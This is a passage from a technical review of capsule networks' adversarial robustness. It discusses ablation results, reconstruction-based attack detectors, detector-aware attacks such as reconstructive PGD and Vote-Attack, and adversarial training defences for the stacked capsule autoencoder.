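Gu, Tresp and Hu tested the CapsNet's components more thoroughly but, despite their paper's title, ran no attacks. They instead tested three abilities that Sabour and colleagues had claimed for the CapsNet: recognising transformed digits, recognising overlapping digits, and representing properties such as rotation compactly. They wrote that, because attacks and defences keep overtaking each other, "it is difficult to draw a solid conclusion" about adversarial robustness.

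For the first test, they trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits placed at random on a larger black canvas, then tested them on affNIST. They stopped training each of their own networks when its accuracy on ordinary digits reached about 99.22%, so that none would have an advantage from being a better classifier in general. The SCAE's score is a published figure from a model that was 98.5% accurate on ordinary digits.

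| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on affNIST |
|---|---|---|
| CNN with fully connected layers | 35.4 million | 66% |
| CapsNet | 13.5 million | 79% |
| CapsNet without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| SCAE | – | 92.2% |
| Simplified CapsNet | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| CNN with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The CNN in the first row is the one Sabour and colleagues used for comparison in 2017. The CNN in the last row has the same two convolutional layers as the CapsNet, then averages each feature map over the whole image and applies one linear layer. This is a standard design for image classifiers, and it beat every capsule network in the table. The SCAE came close without using labels to learn its capsules.

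The simplified CapsNet, which Gu and Tresp had proposed earlier, has no routing and uses the same transformation matrices for all primary capsules. With $N$ primary capsules and a shared matrix $W_j$ for class $j$, the average vote is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_j\,u_i=W_j\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\Big).$$

The right-hand side averages the capsules over all positions, as global average pooling does, and then applies one linear map. With separate matrices, the network has to relearn what a stroke means at each position. Gu, Tresp and Hu therefore attribute the simplified network's success to pooling, although Sabour and colleagues had introduced capsules partly to avoid a different kind of pooling.

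They attribute the original CapsNet's lead over the first CNN to its larger filters, which were 9 × 9 pixels rather than 5 × 5. Their measurements support this only in part. With 3 × 3 filters in both networks, the CNN led by 65% to 61%, but with 7 × 7 filters the CapsNet led by 76% to about 67%, so something besides filter size must have helped it.

For the ablations, they trained the networks without early stopping and averaged the results over five runs. They started from the simplified CapsNet (93.6% accuracy) on transformed digits and from the full CapsNet (93.3%) on overlapping digits. The table shows the difference each component made, in percentage points.

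| Component | Transformed digits | Overlapping digits |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic routing | −3.5 | +3.2 |
| Separate transformation matrices | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Squashing | +13.1 | +6.0 |
| Class-conditional reconstruction | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Adding routing lowered accuracy on transformed digits from 93.6% to 90.1%, and giving each capsule its own matrices lowered it to 80.5%. Scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs of the simplified network, so the effect of the margin loss may be noise, but the effect of the matrices is far too large to be noise.

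Routing and separate matrices hurt on transformed digits but help on overlapping ones. Overlapping digits require the network to track where each stroke is, and averaging over the whole image discards this information. The CNN that won on transformed digits did much worse than the CapsNet on overlapping digits. A different plain CNN, with fully connected layers and large filters, beat the CapsNet on that task by 97.1% to 95.2%.

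For the third test, the researchers varied one property of a digit, such as its rotation, and measured how concentrated the response was in a few of the sixteen numbers in the correct class's capsule. Removing routing from the CapsNet multiplied this measure by 5 to 24, depending on the property. Squashing and class-conditional reconstruction improved it, and both also work in a CNN.

These results make routing an unlikely source of general robustness. They are weak evidence about attacks, because routing helps on one kind of digit image and hurts on another, and its effect on adversarial images could differ from both.

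### Why robustness to viewpoint does not stop an attacker

Gu distinguishes natural robustness to changes such as noise, weather and random transformations from adversarial robustness to changes chosen to fool the model. AffNIST measures natural robustness. Its transformations have only a few parameters and do not depend on the network under test.

Suppose a network were perfectly robust to them. Let $s(x)$ be its score for the correct class and $T_\theta$ a transformation with six parameters, for shift, rotation, scale and shear, where $\theta=0$ leaves the image unchanged. If the score stays the same under every small transformation, then

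$$\nabla s(x)\cdot\frac{\partial\,T_\theta x}{\partial\theta_k}\Big|_{\theta=0}=0\qquad\text{for } k=1,\dots,6 .$$

These are six conditions on the gradient. A 40 × 40 image has 1,600 pixels, so the score can still be arbitrarily steep in at least 1,594 independent directions, and a white-box attacker will find them.

The size of a change in pixels is also a poor guide to whether it will fool a network. Moving a vertical white stroke 20 pixels tall by one pixel to the side turns 20 pixels black and 20 white, an L2 norm of 6.3. A network that handles this shift may still fail on a perturbation with a norm of 1. For example, the SCAE classified 92.2% of transformed digits correctly, yet Dai and Xiong's OPT attack fooled it on every MNIST image they tried, with a mean norm of 1.08. In the traffic sign experiments in *RobCaps*, the ResNet did better than DeepCaps on transformed images but much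 worse under PGD.

Tolerance to shifts can even make an attack easier. Singla and colleagues constructed a simple case with two classes of one image each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background. Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, and let $d$ be the number of pixels. A linear classifier that knows where the dot is can look at that pixel alone, and an attacker has to change it by 1. If the classifier must give the same answer wherever the dot is, it can rely only on the sum of all pixels. The attacker then subtracts $1/d$ from every pixel, which brings the sum to zero. The L2 norm of this change is

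$$\sqrt{d\cdot\frac1{d^2}}=\frac1{\sqrt d},$$

or 0.036 for a 28 × 28 image, with each pixel changed by about a thousandth. Singla and colleagues proved that very wide two-layer CNNs with global average pooling behave like this classifier on the two dots. This is the operation that did best on transformed digits. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks were harder to fool than shift-invariant CNNs, and making a CNN less shift-invariant made it more robust.

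*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives a second proof, for a simple two-class task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A model that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes to every pixel, but an attacker can defeat it by shifting or rotating the image so that the strong feature ends up among the weak ones. In this task, greater robustness to one kind of attack therefore means less robustness to the other.

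Building in geometry does not always reduce adversarial robustness. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) built CNNs whose internal features rotate and scale along with the image, which is closer to the capsule idea than discarding position. Without adversarial training, these networks were clearly more accurate than standard CNNs under FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger attacks might shrink the gain, as they did for CapsNets.

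An attacker can also choose the geometric transformation. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found rotation-equivariant networks much less vulnerable than regular ones to such attacks, which are where one would most expect them to have an advantage. However, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that gradient methods cannot reliably find the worst rotation or shift. AffNIST's transformations are random, so a good score on it does not establish robustness even to the worst transformation within the same range.

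### Whether capsules form part-whole hierarchies

Most arguments for capsule robustness assume that the trained network breaks an image into parts and assembles them into objects. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) tests this assumption on 121 variants of the CapsNet with dynamic routing, trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. If the capsules form a hierarchy, a part's coupling weights should change with the image, because the same stroke can belong to a 7 in one image and a 4 in another.

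They measured how much each weight varied across images and compared this with ideal routing, in which a capsule always picks one target and uses all targets equally often. In a network with four routing layers, capsules in the two middle layers had the equivalent of fewer than two targets each, so their routes were almost fixed. Only the last routing layer, which is trained directly on the class labels, varied more, with the equivalent of 3.8 targets out of ten.

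The capsules did not behave like part detectors either. All 16 primary capsules were active for every image, so none of them indicated whether a part was present. Their activations also changed when the researchers transformed the image, although a change of viewpoint should alter only a capsule's direction. In the fourth layer, 63% of the capsules were dead, meaning they stayed near zero for all images.

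The dead capsules follow from how the network learns. For a vote $\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i$ and a loss $L$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat u_{j|i}}\,u_i^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}=\sum_j W_{ij}^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat u_{j|i}} .$$

The first is small when the capsule's output is small, and the second is small when its matrices are. Once the output and the matrices are both close to zero, training can hardly change either, and no dead capsule recovered in the experiments. Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest that this wasted capacity is why their networks were more accurate with equal weights than with routing.

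Mitterreiter and colleagues ran no attacks, but their results weaken the argument that a capsule resists attack by checking whether many parts agree. If the coupling weights hardly depend on the image, routing cannot reject votes that an attacker has corrupted. The finding applies best to deep stacks of capsules. Many of the CapsNets in attack experiments have only one routing layer, directly below the classes, where the routes varied most.

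Training may also repair some of this. The thesis *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) reports that capsules trained for low routing entropy, which concentrates the coupling weights on fewer targets, pick out more concise and discriminative relations between parts. However, *Capsule Networks* (2020), which recasts capsules as a probabilistic model, found that such a model may help with equivariance but is "far from sufficient".

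The results on routing do not carry over to the SCAE, because it has no coupling weights and its sparsity losses push it to use every object capsule. Nazabal and colleagues rotated an MNIST 4 through a full circle and found that the same SCAE part capsule covered different strokes at different angles. They argue that an object model built on such parts is "building on shaky foundations". Their finding is consistent with the SCAE's good score on affNIST, where digits are rotated by at most 20 degrees.

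The same researchers ran tests with point constellations that are more directly relevant to the object stage. They counted how often a method recovered a whole scene of squares and triangles, first with exact shapes and then with randomly displaced corners.

| Scenes recovered completely | Exact shapes | Small displacement | Larger displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAE, point version | 36.5% | 13.8% | 3.3% |
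| Routing derived from an explicit model | 66.4% | 60.3% | 37.7% |
| RANSAC | 100% | 96.1% | 84.3% |

The displacements had standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.25, for squares with sides of length 2. RANSAC, a search method from 1981, takes two points, works out where the rest of a known shape would have to be, and checks whether there are points there. The SCAE's encoder makes no such check, and small errors in the parts made it fail on most of the scenes it had got right. An attacker who can slightly change the part poses might exploit the same weakness. But the displacements were random, and Nazabal and colleagues gave RANSAC and the explicit model the true shapes, which the SCAE had to learn. Recovering every object in a scene is also much harder than choosing one of ten digits, so an SCAE that groups some parts wrongly may still get the label right.

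## Detecting attacks by reconstructing the image

The CapsNet of Sabour and colleagues has a decoder that reconstructs the input from a single class capsule. A defender can use it to reject an input as a likely attack if the image reconstructed from the winning capsule differs too much from the input. In one early test on MNIST, this caught practically every successful PGD attack. It caught far fewer on harder images, and attackers who take the decoder into account evade detection much more often.

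### The test and its threshold

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, turned the decoder into a detector. Let $\hat y$ be the class that the network predicts for an image $x$, $v_{\hat y}$ the capsule for that class, and $r(v_{\hat y})$ the image that the decoder draws from it. The network flags $x$ as an attack if

$$\lVert r(v_{\hat y})-x\rVert_2>\theta .$$

To set $\theta$, they measured this distance on clean validation images and took the 95th percentile, so the detector raises a false alarm on about 5% of clean images. Setting $\theta$ requires no examples of attacks, so the threshold isn't tied to one attack method.

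Because the decoder receives only the correct class's capsule in training, it learns to draw 1s from the capsule for 1 and 6s from the capsule for 6. If an attacker changes a 6 slightly so that the network classifies it as a 1, the decoder draws something like a 1. The input still looks like a 6, so the distance between the input and the reconstruction is large.

A false-alarm rate of 5% can be too high when attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, a stream of 100,000 images contains 100 attacks and produces about 5,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, 98% of its alarms would be false. Frosst and colleagues note that the threshold should depend on how likely an attack is, but they did not tune it.

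They also gave decoders to two CNNs to see how much the test depends on capsules. The class-conditional CNN divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class, sums each group to get that class's score, and passes only the highest-scoring group to the decoder. The whole-layer CNN passes the entire layer. All three networks had the same number of parameters and similar clean accuracy. Against white-box BIM, all three detectors worked to some degree on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only the CapsNet's worked on SVHN.

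### An attack that takes the decoder into account

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the decoder as well as through the classifier. Frosst and colleagues tried a version of BIM that does this, and Qin and colleagues developed it into a two-stage "reconstructive attack" in 2019. In each round, the untargeted attack first raises the classification loss $L$ and then lowers the reconstruction error for whatever class the network now predicts:

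$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta+c\,\beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big),$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta-c\,(1-\beta)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta\lVert r(v_{\hat y})-(x+\delta)\rVert_2)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the step size, and $\beta$ sets how the step is split between the two aims. With $c$ = 0.01 and $\beta$ = 0.75, a pixel moves by 0.0075 towards a wrong label and by 0.0025 towards a better reconstruction. Qin and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible.

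They measured the undetected rate, the share of all attacked images that the network misclassifies and the detector fails to flag. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of an untargeted attack, followed by the undetected rate. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for the other two datasets.

| Dataset and attack | CapsNet | Class-conditional CNN | Whole-layer CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
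| MNIST, PGD | 99%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| MNIST, reconstructive PGD | 88.1%, 37.9% | 99.4%, 87.7% | 95.1%, 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD | 87%, 51% | 100%, 24% | 100%, 34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, reconstructive PGD | 84.9%, 75.5% | 91.5%, 86.0% | 98.9%, 90.0% |
| SVHN, PGD | 99%, 68% | 100%, 89% | 100%, 92% |
| SVHN, reconstructive PGD | 98.9%, 97.5% | 99.9%, 99.5% | 100%, 99.9% |

Under ordinary PGD on Fashion-MNIST, the CapsNet's undetected rate was about twice that of the class-conditional CNN, which contradicts the abstract's claim that CapsNets always did better than the CNNs. Under the reconstructive attack, the CapsNet had the lowest undetected rate on every dataset, but this means little on SVHN, where the detector flagged only 1.4% of the successful attacks. That is less than the 5% of clean images it flags by design, so the attack had made these images easier to reconstruct than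 clean ones.

Qin and colleagues stress that the reconstructive attack fools the classifier less often than ordinary PGD, but this holds mainly for MNIST. In the untargeted attacks on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the CapsNet's misclassification rate was at most about two percentage points lower than under PGD.

The detector did better against targeted attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, 29.8% of targeted reconstructive attacks on the CapsNet succeeded undetected, compared with 72.0% on the class-conditional CNN. (The paper's main table gives 84.4% for the CNN, apparently copied from the results of a different attack.) Part of this difference comes from the classifier, because the attack on the CapsNet reached its target on only 53.7% of images. But the detector also flagged 45% of the successful attacks on the CapsNet and only 8% of those on the CNN. A random target is often a very different garment, while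 an untargeted attacker can settle for a similar class, such as T-shirt instead of shirt, which the decoder can reconstruct with little error.

The detector is also useful outside security. Qin and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits with artificial damage such as noise, fog and altered contrast. With altered contrast, the CapsNet misread 92.0% of the digits, but its detector flagged practically all of these errors. The class-conditional CNN misread 72.0%, and its detector missed almost half of those errors.

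### Images that come to resemble the target

Frosst and colleagues noticed that the images produced by successful reconstructive attacks on the CapsNet often looked like the class the attacker wanted. When they attacked ten SVHN images with 0 as the target, several turned into recognisable zeros. If people also see a 0, the network has not made a mistake, and the image hardly counts as adversarial.

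There is a geometric reason to expect this. An attacked image $x+\delta$ passes the test only if the image drawn from the winning capsule lies within $\theta$ of it. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert r(v_{\hat y})-x\rVert_2\;\le\;\theta+\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

The decoder must therefore use the wrong class's capsule to reconstruct an image close to the original. If it can produce only images of a 0 from the capsule for 0, then $x$ must already resemble a 0, or $\delta$ must be large enough to make it resemble one.

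The argument holds only if $\theta$ is small and the decoder draws only members of the right class. The decoder reconstructs even clean photographs badly, which raises $\theta$. Nothing in the original training stops an attacker from pushing the capsule's sixteen numbers to an unusual combination from which the decoder draws some other digit. Frosst and colleagues also warned that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity for complex images, since two images with similar content can have very different pixel values.

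Their own examples are weak evidence for small perturbations. In their BIM tests, the limit on the change to each pixel grew by 0.01 with every step, and they took the pictures after 100 steps. If the same rule applied to those pictures, each pixel could have crossed its whole range. Qin and colleagues repeated the test on SVHN with a limit of 25 out of 255 brightness steps. In a random sample of successful, undetected attacks, many of the CapsNet's images still resembled zeros, while those for the CNNs rarely did. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the CapsNet succeeded much more often between classes that look alike, a pattern absent in the CNNs.

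### Three detectors and a study with people

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020) designed a defence to "deflect" attacks, meaning that an attacker can avoid detection only by producing an image that people would also assign to the target class. During training, they feed the reconstructed image back into the classifier and add a loss that penalises the network if its class differs from that of the input. Background capsules, which belong to no class, help the decoder reconstruct the rest of the image.

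The network flags an input if any of three checks fails:

- **Global threshold:** the reconstruction error from the winning capsule must not exceed $\theta$, as before.
- **Local best:** the winning capsule must give a smaller reconstruction error than every other class capsule.
- **Cycle consistency:** the classifier must assign the redrawn image to the same class as the input.

In one example, the network classifies an attacked 4 as a 3, but the image it reconstructs from the capsule for 3 is still classified as a 4, so the third check fails. This check depends on the new loss. A CapsNet trained without that loss failed the check on 33.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

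Qin and colleagues then built an attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and passing the checks. They gave the cycle-consistency check a weight of 20 and the global threshold a weight of 1. They gave the local-best check a weight of zero because attacking it directly weakened the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a 5% false-alarm rate and changes limited to 8 brightness steps, 28.9% of attacks succeeded undetected. Detector-aware attacks on two earlier detectors, one based on a statistical test and one on a separate classifier, succeeded undetected 97.8% and 98.4% of the time.

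Much of this gap is due to the classifier. The attack fooled the capsule network on only 46.8% of images, whereas attacks on the networks with the earlier detectors succeeded on nearly all images. The three checks caught about 38% of the attacks that fooled the capsule network. Plain PGD, which ignored the checks, reached its target on only 49.3% of images, and Carlini-Wagner, which has no fixed size limit, on 78.0%. Some of these attacks probably failed because they searched poorly, as in other tests on capsule networks. PGD succeeded on every image once the limit exceeded 50 brightness steps, so the attack was not simply broken.

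The black-box results may also be too favourable to the detector. Qin and colleagues made the adversarial images on a second network of the same capsule design, and the detector-aware attack succeeded on 12.9% of CIFAR-10 images. A conventional CNN might have been a better substitute, as the ResNet was in Gu, Wu and Tresp's transfer tests.

In a test of deflection, people recruited online labeled 1,500 SVHN images, and each image received five labels. The perturbation limit was 16 brightness steps. People chose the attacker's target class for 69.7% of the black-box attacks that had fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 14.3% of successful black-box attacks on a CNN.

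This is the best evidence that the defence can force a visible change, though it applies only to a selected group of images. The capsule attacks had to pass three detectors and the CNN attacks had to pass none, so the study cannot separate the effect of capsules from the effect of the detectors. White-box attacks, which are harder to defend against, resembled the target less often. It is also unclear whether the percentages cover all images or only those on which the five people agreed.

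A limit of 16 steps is also fairly large. It allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 3.5 on an SVHN image, almost six times the average Michels and colleagues needed to fool their CapsNet with the Carlini-Wagner attack. On CIFAR-10, Qin and colleagues showed one hand-picked example per class with a limit of 25 steps. They acknowledge that adversarial images on this dataset did not reliably resemble the target.

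### Undetected attacks on Fashion-MNIST

Gu, Wu and Tresp returned to the original single-threshold detector in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*. They trained the CapsNet of Sabour and colleagues and the two CNNs with decoders on Fashion-MNIST, and all three classified 91% to 92% of clean images correctly. They kept the 5% false-alarm rate and combined the reconstructive attack with Vote-Attack, which takes its gradient from the average vote instead of the output capsules. The first two columns of results give the success rate of PGD, then the undetected rate.

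| Network and target of the attack | Attack ignores the detector | Attack includes the detector | Successful detector-aware attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-layer CNN, logits | 100%, 75.7% | 100%, 92.1% | 8% |
| Class-conditional CNN, logits | 97.9%, 67.9% | 96.2%, 81.2% | 16% |
| CapsNet, output capsules | 90.6%, 51.4% | 89.7%, 78.2% | 13% |
| CapsNet, votes | 94.7%, 55.3% | 95.6%, 86.1% | 10% |

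The detector gave the CapsNet a clear lead over the CNNs as long as the attacker ignored the detector. Once the attack included the reconstruction error, the CapsNet's undetected rate rose from 51.4% to 78.2%, and targeting the votes raised it to 86.1%. This last rate is worse than the class-conditional CNN's 81.2% and better than the whole-layer CNN's 92.1%. The detector flagged a tenth of the successful attacks, only twice its rate on clean images.

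The 78.2% is close to the 75.5% that Qin and colleagues had reported for their own reconstructive attack on this dataset, so the weakness was visible before Vote-Attack. Vote-Attack did, however, remove the CapsNet's remaining lead over a CNN with the same kind of decoder.

The two studies disagree about the CNNs when the attacker ignores the detector. Both found that about 51% of attacks on the CapsNet went undetected, but for the class-conditional CNN, Qin and colleagues found 24% and Gu, Wu and Tresp found 67.9%. It is therefore unclear whether the CapsNet or the CNNs detect ordinary attacks better. Differences in training or in the size of the perturbations may explain the disagreement, since an attack that changes an image more than necessary can also make the image harder to reconstruct. Under detector-aware attacks, the two studies' figures for the class-conditional CNN are much closer,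 at 86.0% and 81.2%.

The combined attack on the CapsNet succeeded undetected on 67.1% of MNIST images and 96.8% of SVHN images. Gu, Wu and Tresp did not test the later network, which has three detectors. Its published architecture for SVHN uses a single routing pass, which already gives all votes equal weight, so skipping the routing might help an attacker less.

### Does the detector force visible changes?

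An undetected rate of 86.1% would matter less if most of those images had come to look like the class the network assigned to them, but nobody has measured how many did. Gu, Wu and Tresp inspected randomly selected SVHN images attacked with 0 as the target and a limit of 12 brightness steps. Some had come to look like zeros to a human, but others had not, especially images with a large digit or thin strokes. They saw no obvious difference between images made with Vote-Attack and those made by attacking the output capsules.

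On small images of digits, an attacker who wants a particular wrong label and must keep the reconstruction error low often ends up making the image look like that digit. The detector does not guarantee this, and on CIFAR-10 the effect is unreliable even with all three checks. Repeating the SVHN study with white-box Vote-Attack images and a CNN that has the same detectors would show how much of the effect is due to capsules.

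Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, tested the detector on adversarial patches, which are conspicuous printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene. A patch has to work on many images at once. They simulated patches covering 40% of the image, because smaller ones rarely fooled the networks, and chose the patch that best evaded each detector.

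On CIFAR-10, these patches fooled the network and escaped detection on 47.2% of images for a CapsNet with EM routing, 29.4% for a modified CapsNet and 35.6% for a CNN. The detectors caught about a fifth of the successful patches. On MNIST they caught a larger share, but the patches succeeded on at most 5.2% of images even before detection. Deng and colleagues conclude that the detector remains somewhat effective against patches but becomes less so as the images become more complex. The capsule networks had no consistent advantage over the CNN, which was the hardest of the three to fool on SVHN.

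### Reconstruction error in the SCAE

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether the SCAE's reconstruction error can be used to detect attacks. Dai and Xiong tested no detector in their attack paper. In their later work on defences, they cite the detectors for CapsNets but use the SCAE's reconstruction error only during training.

The CapsNet test does not carry over directly to the SCAE, because the SCAE reconstructs the image from its part capsules, before it infers any object or class. Its reconstruction error measures how well the parts account for the pixels. If an attack lowers only the object presences and leaves the parts unchanged, the SCAE would still reconstruct the image correctly and the test would miss the attack. If the attack corrupts the parts, the error might rise. Measuring the error on attacked images would therefore also help show which of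 the two stages failed.

A closer equivalent would reconstruct the image from the object capsules. An experimenter could keep only the object capsules typical of the assigned cluster, place the templates at the poses these capsules predict, and compare the result with the input. If the SCAE had labelled a 7 as a 1, the reconstruction should look like a 1.

The likelihood of the parts given the objects is a less promising way to detect attacks. Its mixture weights $\pi_{k,m}$ depend only on the relative sizes of the presences. If an attack halves the presence $a_k$ of every object capsule, the numerator and denominator of each weight both halve, so the weights stay the same. If the predicted poses also stay the same, the likelihood does not change.

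It may be simpler to check how far the presence vector lies from its nearest cluster centre. In the invented example with five capsules, the squared distance was 0.001 for the clean image and 0.808 for the attacked one. OPT returns the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so its images probably tend to lie near the boundary between clusters, where clean MNIST images are rare. An attacker who knew the cluster centres could respond by moving the presence vector all the way to another centre, but that would probably take a larger perturbation.

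## Training capsule networks to resist attack

A detector leaves the network unchanged and tries to reject attacked images. In adversarial training, the defender attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote this aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

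The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta$. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked image. This loss compares the network's output with the correct label $y$, so CapsNets can use the method directly because they learn from labelled images. The SCAE can't, because it learns without labels and an image has no class until k-means assigns its presence vector to a cluster.

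### Three defences for the SCAE

For their defences, Dai and Xiong replaced the missing label with other targets. They call their three methods adversarial training (AT), adversarial distillation (AD) and hybrid adversarial training (HAT).

AT uses the clean image as the target. The SCAE normally learns to redraw its own input. In AT, it receives the attacked image $x'$ but has to redraw the clean image $x$:

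$$\mathcal L_{AT}(x',x)=\mathcal L_{\text{other}}(x')+\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(x',x).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how far the redrawn image is from $x$, and $\mathcal L_{\text{other}}$ contains the remaining terms of the SCAE's loss, such as the sparsity losses. Suppose the attack darkens a pixel from 0.9 to 0.7. Redrawing it as 0.7 would give no error in normal training but an error of 0.2 in AT, so the network has to learn to undo the change. Dai and Xiong alternate between clean and attacked batches for 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

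The SCAE reconstructs the image from its part capsules, so the new target corrects the parts directly but the object presences only indirectly. A network could reconstruct the clean image perfectly and still get the object presences wrong.

AD adds a target for the presences. Dai and Xiong first train an ordinary SCAE on clean images as a teacher, then train a student with the same architecture on

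$$\mathcal L_{AD}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{AT}(x',x)+\lambda\,\lVert E_{\text{teacher}}(x)-E_{\text{student}}(x')\rVert_2 .$$

The teacher processes the clean image, and the student processes the attacked one. If the teacher gives two capsules presences of 0.95 and 0.05 and the student gives them 0.35 and 0.25, the distance is 0.63. The suppression attack increases this distance by lowering the presences of the active capsules, so the second term trains the student to resist that drop. Dai and Xiong set $\lambda$ to 0.5. On clean batches, both networks receive the same image.

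Hybrid adversarial training (HAT) consists of 50 epochs of adversarial distillation followed by 50 epochs of adversarial training. Dai and Xiong added the second phase to remove weaknesses they feared the student model would inherit from its unprotected teacher.

The paper's formulas and pseudocode disagree on the order of the clean and attacked images. The pseudocode for the second phase of HAT, read literally, has the network reconstruct the attacked image from the clean one. The written description makes the intended direction clear, and the public code would show which version the experiments used.

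Dai and Xiong make the attacked images with the faster version of OPT, using 150 steps per image. Since they attack every second batch, this adds an average of 75 attack steps per training image in each epoch. They use the SCAE's optional linear classifier to check whether an attack has succeeded, because k-means would need repeated refitting as the network changed. The linear classifier learns from labels, so labels influence which attacked images the network trains on, although they do not appear in the losses above.

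### Accuracy with and without the defences

Dai and Xiong attacked the trained models with OPT and limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 4 for MNIST and 5 for Fashion-MNIST. Each cell gives the accuracy on clean images, then on attacked images. The last row is an ablation that replaces the AD phase of HAT with 50 epochs of normal training.

| Training | MNIST, prior | MNIST, posterior | Fashion-MNIST, prior | Fashion-MNIST, posterior |
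|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.4%, 0.4% | 97.6%, 0.8% | 67.7%, 3.8% | 66.8%, 1.9% |
| AT | 85.2%, 58.6% | 81.0%, 64.5% | 58.9%, 20.7% | 59.6%, 37.9% |
| AD | 97.7%, 66.8% | 97.9%, 58.3% | 61.2%, 36.2% | 61.0%, 25.6% |
| HAT | 95.2%, 81.4% | 95.9%, 82.1% | 59.2%, 37.4% | 61.0%, 37.2% |
| Normal, then AT | 96.7%, 42.2% | 96.9%, 51.9% | 60.1%, 33.3% | 61.7%, 33.9% |

On MNIST, HAT was clearly the best defence. With the posterior classifier, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 82.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

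On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack with HAT was only about 37%, partly because the model already misclassified about 40% of clean images. But accuracy under attack was only 61% of clean accuracy, compared with 86% on MNIST, so the weak classifier does not explain the whole difference. With the posterior classifier, AT did about as well as HAT, since the 0.7-percentage-point gap between them is within the sampling error for 5,000 images.

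AT's low clean accuracy seems to come mostly from training on attacked images from the start, before the network has learned useful parts and objects. Dai and Xiong attribute it to the lack of a teacher, but in the ablation, normal training followed by AT also had no teacher and still reached about 97% clean accuracy on MNIST.

The teacher seems to improve robustness, but the ablation probably exaggerates its effect. Replacing AD with normal training reduced MNIST accuracy under attack from 82.1% to 51.9%, a drop of 30 percentage points. However, this change both removed the teacher and halved the number of epochs with attacked images. AT used attacked images in all 100 epochs, as HAT did, and reached 64.5% without a teacher. By that comparison, the teacher adds about 18 points, some of which reflect HAT's better clean accuracy. An SCAE that learned from a teacher on clean images only, then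 was trained with AT, would help separate the two effects.

The evidence that adversarial distillation (AD) passes on the teacher's weaknesses is mixed. On both datasets, AD was less accurate under attack than adversarial training (AT) with the posterior classifier but more accurate with the prior one. The teacher also never processes an attacked image, so the student can copy only how it arranges clean images, including any that lie close to a cluster boundary.

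Dai and Xiong report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much these figures depend on chance. HAT's advantage on MNIST is large and appears with both classifiers. The smaller differences on Fashion-MNIST are less reliable.

### Weaknesses of the test

The L2 limits of 4 and 5 were generous to the attacker, at about three and a half times the mean norms of the perturbations that fooled undefended models in Dai and Xiong's attack paper. Perturbations as large as these limits can be visible, although Dai and Xiong call them imperceptible.

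An accuracy of 82.1% at such a large limit would be impressive if OPT searched well, because about four in five MNIST images would then need a perturbation several times larger than on an undefended model. But accuracy could also be this high because OPT searches badly on the defended model.

The second possibility is important because of how the limit works. The published algorithm looks for the smallest successful perturbation and has no step that enforces a limit, so Dai and Xiong probably applied the limit afterwards and counted larger perturbations as failures. If a perturbation of 3 would fool the model but OPT finds only one of 4.2, the attack counts as a failure and the model looks more robust than it is. OPT is prone to this error because it tends to overshoot the cluster boundary.

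Training may also have made the gradients less useful. A sigmoid with an input of 3 has an output of 0.95 and a slope of 0.045. With an input of 8, the output is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003, or 135 times smaller. A defended SCAE that learned to produce larger inputs to its sigmoids would be harder for OPT to attack, even if a small change to the image could still switch off the capsule. OPT can compensate by raising the weight $\alpha$, but this makes the perturbations larger. An attack adapted to the defence could lower the inputs to the sigmoids instead of their outputs. Dai and Xiong did not try this or report the defended models' presences.

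They also trained and tested the models with nearly the same attack. Both versions of OPT lower the summed presence of the active set and differ mainly in the optimiser. A model can learn to protect those capsules without becoming robust to an attack that raises the presence of another class's capsules. GDU and PSC would have been easy to add as tests, although they are also designed to suppress the active set. An attack that moves the presence vector towards another cluster centre, or perturbations made on a different network, would be more informative.

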